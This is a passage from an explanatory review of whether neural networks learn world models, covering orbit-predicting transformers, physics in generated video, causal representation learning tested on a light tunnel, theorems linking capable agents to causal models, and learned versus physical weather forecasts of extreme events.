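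Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other times. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though the models' training text almost certainly included Newton's law. This result is now mostly of historical interest, since all three models are out of date and the test covered only five solar systems.

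Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether AI models had so far progressed from making predictions to forming world models, not whether they were capable of it.

### Smoothness, stability and locality

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined why the orbit network failed and whether they could fix it. They started with its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate of a planet's position into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. Each symbol was initially represented by a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn how far apart the bins are, just as Othello-GPT had to learn which squares are neighbors.

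The network learned these distances only partly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each bin's real coordinate from the network's internal numbers. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. In the coordinates the probe recovered, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that can't measure distance accurately can't calculate a force that depends on 1/r². A linear probe might miss a map stored in another form, as the first Othello probes did, but the poor fit plausibly explains at least part of the failure.

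In smaller experiments with simple waves, the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. According to the formula Liu and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Using 128 bins instead of 7,000 helped a great deal, but enlarging the internal lists of numbers did not. However, coarse bins make the predictions less precise.

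Another option is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This builds in *smoothness*, the assumption that nearby positions are similar. Vafa and colleagues had tried it and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. In a long forecast, each predicted position becomes an input to the next prediction, so a small early mistake could send the planet into the sun or out of the system. Bins limit this because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions.

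To make the forecasts stable, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, networks that used ordinary coordinates beat those that used bins at every training set size.

The improved network still did not learn Newton's method. It could look back over 100 positions, and its activations contained the shape and orientation of the ellipse. The force calculation needs only the last two positions, so Liu and colleagues shortened the network's memory to two. This builds in *locality*, the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past. They then used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity, with these approximate R² scores:

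| Positions in memory | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 | Less accurate |

Changes to the input, the training and the memory were enough for a transformer to learn a representation very close to Newton's force, so the original failure was not inherent in transformers. None of these changes built in any information about gravity. They also rely on much weaker assumptions than those of Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbit data in 2023 using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

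But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they chose their assumptions. They tried a memory of two positions because Newton's equation needs two. If they had chosen by forecast accuracy, they would have picked the network that fitted ellipses, which made better long forecasts. Researchers studying an unfamiliar system would not know how much memory to allow or, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, which quantities to probe for.

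The new task was also easier. Every system had one planet, and the star's mass was always the same, so the network could not learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle situations far outside its training data, but their experiments don't test this. The network has no input for a second star, so it would need further changes to make the correction in the worked example.

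### Physical laws in generated video

Video generators raise the same question, because a clip can look convincing even if the motion in it is wrong. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained models from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of moving balls. For balls moving at constant speed, the largest of the three main models had a velocity error of 0.012 when size and speed were within the training range, but 0.427 outside it. Larger models and more data did not fix this. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training clip, so a model trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions, might make a slow ball turn around. The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects, where the share of implausible clips fell from 67 to 10 percent as the training data grew from 6 combinations to 60.

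Current video models still make basic physics errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 40 simple experiments, using software to measure positions, angles and times in the clips. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8 out of 100. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected containers. They averaged only 26.6 on free fall, even though every free-fall clip passed a check for visual consistency. Simulated clips with correct physics averaged 97.5 on the physical measurements, so faulty measurement probably doesn't explain most of the low scores, though generated clips may be harder to measure. Six video models tested in *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) similarly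 scored around 0.8 out of 1 for visual quality but at most 0.42 for physical consistency.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that video models can learn physical laws. Li and colleagues took six models already trained on large amounts of video and trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips of lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling. Nothing in this training directly rewarded following physical laws. A real pendulum takes about 7 percent longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees, an effect that was barely present in the clips. Given two seconds of correct motion, five of the six models reproduced the effect. Given a single frame, only Alibaba's Wan did, in three of four runs, and Tencent's Hunyuan left the lamp motionless at 60 degrees. A model that has learned the law can therefore still produce a wrong video if it starts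 from a wrong state, much as the taxi network could make an illegal turn because it had lost track of the car. Wan also swung lamps at roughly the right rate when they were longer or shorter than any in the clips. Li and colleagues then trained two small models from scratch on the same clips. The small models' errors were about half as large as Wan's on scenes like those in training, but when a scene contained three hanging objects, the small models merged the objects into one.

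## Causal representation learning and the light tunnel test

To get a network to represent Newton's force, researchers chose assumptions that suited a law they already knew. Researchers in causal representation learning look for assumptions that also work when nobody knows the law, or even which quantities it relates. They want to find causes as well as make accurate predictions, because a pattern in past data can lead to wrong predictions once someone acts on it.

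Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate this with storks, whose numbers predict birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Suppose economic development reduces both. Let Z be a country's level of development, X its number of storks and Y its birth rate, each measured as a difference from the average in convenient units:

Z := U₁

X := −2Z + U₂

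Y := −3Z + U₃

The symbol := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random influences, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A structural causal model is a set of assignments like these, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes and its own random influence. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged.

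In this model, X has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance of X and Y is (−2) × (−3) = 6, so the best straight-line prediction of Y from X is (6/5)X = 1.2X. This works well for countries that nobody has interfered with. Suppose a government then releases storks until X = 5. The straight line predicts a birth rate 6 units above average. But the intervention only replaces the second assignment with X := 5, and X doesn't appear in the third, so the expected birth rate stays at 0.

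Records of storks and births alone are not enough to determine how the two are causally related. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else might cause both, and all three models can be made to produce exactly the same data.

Schölkopf and colleagues also argue that causal models should cope better with distribution shift. Altitude affects temperature, for example, so a rule for predicting temperature from altitude should work about as well in Switzerland as in Austria. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not, because it also depends on how many weather stations each country has at each height. If a change in conditions usually affects only a few of the assignments, a system with the right causal model can keep the rest.

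### Learning the variables as well as the links

Most work on causality starts from variables that people have chosen. A camera provides only pixels, and no single pixel is a cause in the way that a cup's position is. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore want systems to learn the variables and the causal links between them from raw data. People would supply general assumptions instead of the model itself. This leaves much more to learning than Marcus's proposal to build in frameworks for objects, space, time and causation. If it worked, it would address the problem of choosing categories, which troubled Cyc's staff and Uber's engineers.

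The main difficulty is that many different sets of variables can explain the same data. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let z₁ be the cup's position and z₂ the knife's. Suppose they are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the robot's two sensors measures a weighted sum of the two positions. In matrix form, x = Az.

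Now rotate the variables by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These new variables explain the readings equally well:

1. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables like these, which are sums of independent Gaussians, zero covariance means that they are independent.
3. If R is the matrix of the rotation, then w = Rz and z = Rᵀw. The readings are therefore x = (ARᵀ)w, which is another weighted sum of two independent Gaussian variables.

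The same argument works for every angle, because the probability density of z depends only on z₁² + z₂², and a rotation doesn't change that sum. A learner that isn't given A or z can't determine which pair produced the readings, however many it collects.

The wrong pair can still predict the readings perfectly, but if the robot acts on it by raising w₁ by 1 and holding w₂ fixed, the cup and the knife both move by about 0.71. For the same reason, an engineer could not correct the cup's position by editing one number.

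A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to harmless relabelling. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition for the variables:

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j))

Z* contains the true variables and Z the learned ones. The function π may change their order, and each ψⱼ may reversibly change the scale of one variable, for example from inches to centimeters. Neither change mixes the variables for the cup with those for the knife, but a 45-degree rotation does.

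### Interventions, environments and time

Suppose someone jostles the cup so that the variance of its position rises from 1 to 4, without touching the knife. The true positions are still independent, but the covariance of w₁ and w₂ is now (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A learner that assumes the real variables stay independent can therefore reject w₁ and w₂. Rotating the true positions by an angle θ gives a covariance of −1.5 × sin 2θ. This is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation merely swaps the variables or reverses their signs.

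A change of environment can have the same effect without a deliberate intervention. The second set of readings might come from a kitchen where people move cups around more. But a change that gave both the cup and the knife a variance of 4 would not help, because every rotation would fit as well as before. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that changes of environment identify the variables only if the model restricts what may change. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) adds that more environments give stronger results but make data collection more expensive.

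Data recorded over time can help too. Suppose the cup's position at one moment has a correlation of 0.9 with its position at the next, and the knife's has a correlation of 0.5. If neither object affects the other, the cup's position now is uncorrelated with the knife's position a moment later. For the rotated variables, the correlation between w₁ now and w₂ a moment later is (0.5 − 0.9)/2 = −0.2, which shows that they are mixtures. This method fails if both objects move equally predictably, because the correlation between w₁ and the later w₂ is then zero.

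Cameras are harder than these sensors, because pixels are not simple weighted sums of positions. Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved an identifiability theorem for such cases in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023). Its main assumptions are:

- Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise.
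- The hidden variables determine the observations exactly, and different hidden values always give different observations. The function that connects them can be highly nonlinear.
- The data include an undisturbed environment and, for each hidden variable, an environment in which an intervention changed only that variable.

If the interventions cut each variable off from its usual causes, unlimited data determine the hidden variables and the links between them, up to order and scale. The theorem covers a wide range of ways to turn causes into images, and it doesn't require knowing which variable changed in which environment. However, it assumes that the camera adds no noise, and it requires experimenters to arrange an intervention on every variable before they know what the variables are.

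### A device whose causes are known

Researchers have mostly tested such methods on artificial data generated to fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical device instead. The device, a light tunnel, is a long chamber with a colored light source at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizing filters sit in between and block more or less light depending on the angle between them. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angle of each filter. These five inputs are the true causes, so the researchers could check whether a method had found them.

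The physics is simple. The lights affect the brightness of the image almost linearly, except where the center is overexposed. The polarizers scale the light by roughly cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), plus a small constant because they never block it completely. Reflections from the polarizers' frames form a halo at the edge of the image, from which each angle can be worked out separately. When Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images labelled with the true settings, it recovered all five settings from new images, so the images contained the necessary information.

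They also built a simulator that produced similar images and sensor readings without noise. A method that worked on the simulated data but failed on the real data would probably be sensitive to something in the real optics or sensors. They tested one method from each of three families.

The contrastive learning method of Buchholz and colleagues compares data from different environments. Gamella and colleagues followed its assumptions about the causes and collected 10,000 images in each of six environments. They left one environment undisturbed and intervened on a single input in each of the other five.

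**Multiview learning** is designed to find causes shared by different kinds of measurement. For example, the camera image depends on all five inputs and one angle sensor depends only on the first polarizer, so the first polarizer is their shared cause. The researchers specified which parts of the method's representations the measurements should share.

**Learning from sequences.** The CITRIS method learns from changes over time. At each step, the researchers told it which input, if any, they had intervened on.

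| Method | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average correlation with the true causes | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph of causal links | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Multiview: shared causes recovered | The three colors, but not the two angles | About the same |
| CITRIS: average R² for each cause from its own learned variables | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A perfect method would score 1 on correlation and R² and make no errors in the graph. On the real data, the contrastive method produced very different graphs across five runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

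### Why the methods failed

The contrastive method's failure is the easiest to explain. The method did fairly well in the simulator, where the inputs fully determined the image. In the tunnel, the light source flickers at 2,000 cycles per second and the sensors add noise, some of which depends on the polarizer angles. The noise may hide the small changes caused by interventions, which the method has to detect. Its theorem is still valid, but it assumes a noise-free camera, which the tunnel did not have.

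The parts of the multiview method that processed the angle sensors learned the polarizer angles, which those sensors report almost directly. The part that processed images didn't, even though a network of the same design had found the angles in images when trained with labels. After seeing the results, Gamella and colleagues guessed that the angles may be hard to find in images without labels, whereas the red, green and blue lights correspond closely to the camera's color channels.

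They could not explain why CITRIS, which has many interacting parts, failed. The problem also occurred in the simulator, so noise in the real device can't be the whole reason. They had left out a step in the original procedure that uses the true causes to choose among trained versions, because a real user would not have access to those causes. This was a fair choice for testing practical use, though it may have lowered the score.

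A mistake in running the methods seems less likely because Gamella and colleagues reproduced experiments from the original papers, tried many training settings, and got help from the developers of the first two methods. But they acknowledge that a different network design or more data might have made the multiview method or CITRIS work. Because the researchers chose the causal links among the inputs, the test concerns how causes turn into measurements, not whether real causes follow the equations that the methods assume.

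The network trained with labels succeeded because people had already decided that the colors and angles were the variables to find. Current methods seem much better at estimating variables that people have chosen than at working out which variables to estimate.

### Results from 2026

Even when people supply the variables, finding the causal links between them can be hard. In *CausalArena* (2026), an established method called GIES found 72 percent of the true links in light tunnel data that included interventions, but only 42 percent of the links it proposed were correct. A newer method, CauScale, proposed links that were correct 79 percent of the time but found only 26 percent of the true ones. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on the tunnel from a model trained only on synthetic causal systems. That model also received the measured variables, so its success doesn't show that a system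 can find them in images.

The largest success in recovering the variables themselves comes from LeCun's program of predicting in a compressed space. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar representations to neighboring moments. To prevent collapse, it also requires the representations to follow a Gaussian distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this recovers the hidden variables. They assume that the variables are independent standard Gaussians and that each changes according to

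z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. The observations can be a complicated nonlinear function of z. If the encoder has as many outputs as there are hidden variables and training reaches its best possible result, the learned representation is exactly Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof works because nonlinear distortions are harder to predict. Split one learned number into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. Its correlation from one moment to the next is

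w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, an encoder output that is purely linear in the variables has a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring moments, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. An encoder that makes its outputs at neighboring moments as similar as possible therefore has to use only linear terms. But time order can't remove the remaining rotation here, because every variable is equally predictable.

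In simulated tests, this kind of training recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables with an R² above 0.999. It did the same for 4,096 variables when the researchers used larger training batches. The approach can therefore work at a large scale, though the researchers gave the encoder a structure that matched how they had scrambled the variables.

The results were worse for a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the encoder recovered them with an R² of 0.95. When the images came from a trained policy moving the arm toward its goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.50. The policy violated the assumptions by keeping the arm in a small part of its range, and in other ways too. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, which also produced the best of the taxi networks.

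Klindt and colleagues prove that the leftover rotation doesn't change the actions or the cost of a plan if that cost depends only on distances in the space of hidden variables. A robot arm could therefore reach a target using the rotated variables, but because these mix the original variables, an engineer still couldn't point to the number that represents one joint.

DSReg removes the rotation by finding the orientation with the sparsest dependencies between variables and measurements. If the cup affects only the first sensor and the knife only the second, there are two dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each variable affects both sensors, so there are four. Zheng and colleagues prove that this method recovers each variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of measurements and the effects don't cancel each other out. One variable may still affect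 everything that another does and more, as when lighting affects every pixel.

On images from simulated scenes, DSReg separated the variables about as well as a method that used the true labels to find the best rotation. But DSReg starts from a representation like LeJEPA's, so it works less well when LeJEPA's assumptions fail. Zheng and colleagues tested it only on simulated or rendered data. The light tunnel might be a hard case for DSReg because both polarizers dim nearly the whole image and may affect almost the same pixels.

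Some methods have made accurate predictions on real data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes a causal model of how cells respond when scientists alter their genes. For 14 single-gene changes, its predictions of average gene activity matched held-out cells with a mean R² of 0.99, and it also generalized to combinations of changes absent from its training. The true hidden causes in these cells aren't known, so the results support the model's predictions more than its account of the causes.

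Scores for how well a method recovers the true causes are not fully reliable, even when those causes are known. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every metric for this purpose fails in at least one common setting. A high score on artificial data may therefore reflect the choice of metric as well as the quality of the method.

### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Other researchers start from an agent's good behavior and work out what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

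A small example shows how decisions can reveal such a model. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether a machine will fail, and the machine fails with probability p = 0.8 when it is hot. We don't know p, but we can choose a probability q and tell the agent its value. With probability q, we heat the machine and leave it alone. Otherwise, we force it to keep working. The chance of failure is then qp. A perfect agent predicts failure when qp is above ½, so it changes its prediction at q = 1/(2p), which is 0.625. From that switching point, we can calculate p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If we cool the machine instead and the agent switches at q = 0.833, the failure probability is now 0.6, so we can infer that temperature affects failure.

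An imperfect agent gives a less exact estimate of p. Let δ be its regret, the most it may lose compared with the best possible decision. In this example, a wrong prediction loses |1 − 2qp| points on average, so the agent may switch wherever this loss is at most δ. The estimate then lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.05, that is between 0.76 and 0.84.

The general theorem has the same form. From the agent's decisions, it is possible to construct a causal model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

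|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for each relevant variable v. The bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model covers everything in the environment that affects the agent's reward, including variables that the agent can't observe. With imperfect agents, the construction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under such shifts.

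The theorem makes demanding assumptions about the agent, which has to do well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others. The agent's best decision also has to depend on the conditions, and the theorem excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable never affects the expected reward. The agent's decision must not change the environment, so the theorem applies to a system that classifies X-rays but not to one that drives a car. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to tasks in which decisions do change the environment.

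### Agents that reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. The paper is partly a reply to Brooks's view that an agent doesn't need a model because it can look at the world. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see the current one. They also assume that the probabilities of moving between states never change and that every state is reachable from every other.

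The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. It must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can then estimate P, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

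The method uses either-or goals. As a simplified example, suppose a robot can try a sticky door 100 times and can choose to aim for either at most k openings or more than k. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it. We can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches. More tries allow a finer estimate, which is why the error falls as n grows.

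For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 10 percentage points when an event has a probability of 50 percent. When the probability is 1 percent, the bound is about 2 percentage points, which is twice the probability. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating the rare event as impossible, even though that event might matter most in a safety-critical system.

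An agent whose goals concern only the next step may not need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. Brooks's simplest robots, which mostly reacted to their sensors, are close to this case.

The researchers tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, with an error that fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result can hold even when its assumptions don't, at least in a small environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state.

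A model of this kind can omit causal relationships. If temperature and pressure change during the same step, the probabilities of the next state may be the same whether temperature affects pressure or pressure affects temperature. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which affects the other, but it would need to know this to cope with an intervention on one of them. In this sense, adapting to changed conditions requires more knowledge than reaching new goals.

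### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems support the view that capable systems learn world models without anyone writing them. But the theorems are about information in an agent's behavior, not a component inside it. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. The information could be spread across a network in a form that nobody can read or edit.

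The extracted model could be readable, since in the 20-state experiment it is a table of probabilities. But to build the table, a researcher has to know the possible states beforehand and test the agent on many carefully chosen goals. The 2024 method similarly needs a list of the variables in the environment and a way to intervene on them. Neither theorem helps with finding the right variables, which the methods tested in the light tunnel failed to do.

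Accuracy is also limited to what the agent does well. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent is not competent, its behavior fits more than one model of the environment, including wrong ones. The taxi network trained on shortest paths, for example, handled detours too poorly to meet the standard that would guarantee a good map.

This makes the theorems hard to use as evidence that a system is reliable. Under the theorems, good behavior across many conditions implies an accurate model, but an engineer usually wants to infer good behavior from an accurate model. To apply the 2024 theorem to a medical system, for example, the engineer would first have to show that the system makes good decisions under every relevant change in patients and treatments, which would already establish most of the reliability claim.

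## Weather forecasting: physical equations and learned models

Weather forecasters can check a model's behavior directly by comparing each forecast, within days, with the weather that followed. They also run programs that solve physical equations alongside neural networks trained on past weather, which gives them two kinds of world model of the same atmosphere.

### How each kind of model makes a forecast

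A physical model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. Equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture give how fast each value changes. The model uses these rates to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast.

Suppose the air in one cell is at 17°C, the air in the cell 9 km to the west is at 20°C, and the wind blows from the west at 10 m/s. In five minutes the air moves 3 km, a third of a cell, so in the simplest scheme the first cell's temperature rises by a third of the difference, to 18°C. A real model also calculates the effects of sunlight, pressure and rain, and how the new temperatures change the wind.

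Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a grid cell, so the equations can't represent them directly. Scientists write approximate formulas for their average effect and tune the constants by hand. So although a physical weather model is an explicit world model, only part of it is established physical law.

Each forecast also needs a starting point, called an analysis, which is a weather center's best estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Centers make it by combining a recent short forecast with new observations. Because the analysis is never exact, they run the model many times with small variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble.

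The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model, AIFS, as a regular service since February 2025, alongside its physical model, the IFS. As Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) explain in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, AIFS takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

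AIFS learned mostly from the 1979 to 2022 portion of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by running an older version of the IFS and correcting it with observations, so a physical model filled gaps in the observations. AIFS also starts each forecast from an analysis that the IFS helped to produce. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that forecasters could have done without the equations, although researchers have begun to build networks that forecast directly from observations.

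### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

On weather from 2023, which was not in its training data, AIFS forecasts several days out were about as accurate as IFS forecasts with lead times 12 to 24 hours shorter.

An earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more rain from convection, the rising of warm air, than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues built two rules into the end of the network:

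total rain = max(0, x)

convective rain = c × total rain, with c limited to between 0 and 1

Here x and c come from the rest of the network. The rules make both errors impossible, whatever the weights are. A version retrained without the first rule forecast rain only about as well as the old one, so that rule also made rain forecasts more accurate. But the rules don't enforce conservation of mass or energy, and AIFS still predicts heavy rain too rarely.

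Forecasting a hurricane means predicting both its track, which depends mainly on large-scale winds, and its intensity, which also depends on small-scale processes near its center. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind trained a network on ECMWF analyses and records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The records were important because the analyses are too coarse to show a storm's strongest winds. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the network's position predictions five days ahead were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. Its wind-speed predictions three days ahead were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a high-resolution US model designed for hurricanes.

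The network has also done well in live use. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6 of the 2026 season, it had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days, but only matched them on intensity. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly forecast a track toward the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

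A model with a low average error can still change sharply from one forecast to the next. DeepMind's model had the most accurate track for Hurricane Lowell in September, but that track shifted erratically before settling, while the official forecast changed gradually. Erratic shifts matter to officials deciding whether to order an evacuation. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, as saying that individual models can "wildly flip" between forecasts, so specialists still decide which ones to trust for a given storm.

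### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a neural network forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, a learned global model that takes relatively little compute to train. Low pressure at the center of a tropical cyclone indicates a strong storm, so they removed every moment from the 1979–2015 training data when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This excluded a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Category 3 and above.

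They also trained networks on the full data and on three other reduced sets, with five networks for each of the five sets, or 25 in all. They then tested the networks' forecasts of 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About as good |
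| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Many western Pacific storms reached Category 5 |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Many Atlantic storms reached Category 5 |

The networks trained without strong cyclones usually predicted that a storm would stop strengthening near the highest intensity in their training data. If a forecast began with a storm already above that intensity, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather and weaker cyclones, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores.

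Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures remained in the training data but didn't help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. Like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law, FourCastNet seems to have learned patterns that carry over to similar cases but not a law that holds for stronger storms. Sun and colleagues expect the same limit in other learned models because those models are trained in much the same way. This is plausible, but the experiment covers only one network and one kind of extreme.

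### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on many more extremes. They counted a record whenever an ERA5 value in 2018 or 2020 was more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

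The learned models mostly did better than HRES over all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors depended much less on that margin.

Choosing test cases by the observed weather can favor a model that predicts too many extremes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

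In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison was also unfair because the learned models had been trained to minimize squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of 40°C and a 70 percent chance of 34°C, and the local record is 38°C. The average is 35.8°C, so a network that minimizes the expected squared error will not predict a record. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may reach 40°C.

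Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which can represent both outcomes, using heat forecasts for 2022 from two DeepMind models, the IFS, and the IFS after a standard statistical correction. The second column below covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The third column covers forecasts three days ahead and uses the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities.

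| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement over the IFS in probabilities of records |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast (operational version) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The ranking depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. ERA5 has about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis has 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which the DeepMind models had also trained. Results were mixed when forecasts were compared with ERA5, but the DeepMind models won again when the comparison used 5,778 weather stations, by 7 and 10 percent at three days.

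These results weaken the claim that learned models are worse at forecasting record heat, but Wessel and colleagues say the results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A record temperature for London might be ordinary in Madrid, so training data that covers both cities may already include similar heat. The cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed had no counterpart in the training data, so their experiment is a better test of whether a network can extrapolate.

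Learned ensembles also still have trouble forecasting cyclone strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's FGN forecast locations better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But the strongest winds it predicted were too weak for much of the forecast, while the IFS stayed closer to the reference. DeepMind's hurricane model uses the same method as FGN but is also trained on storm records, which reduces this problem.

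### Physical balance and small disturbances

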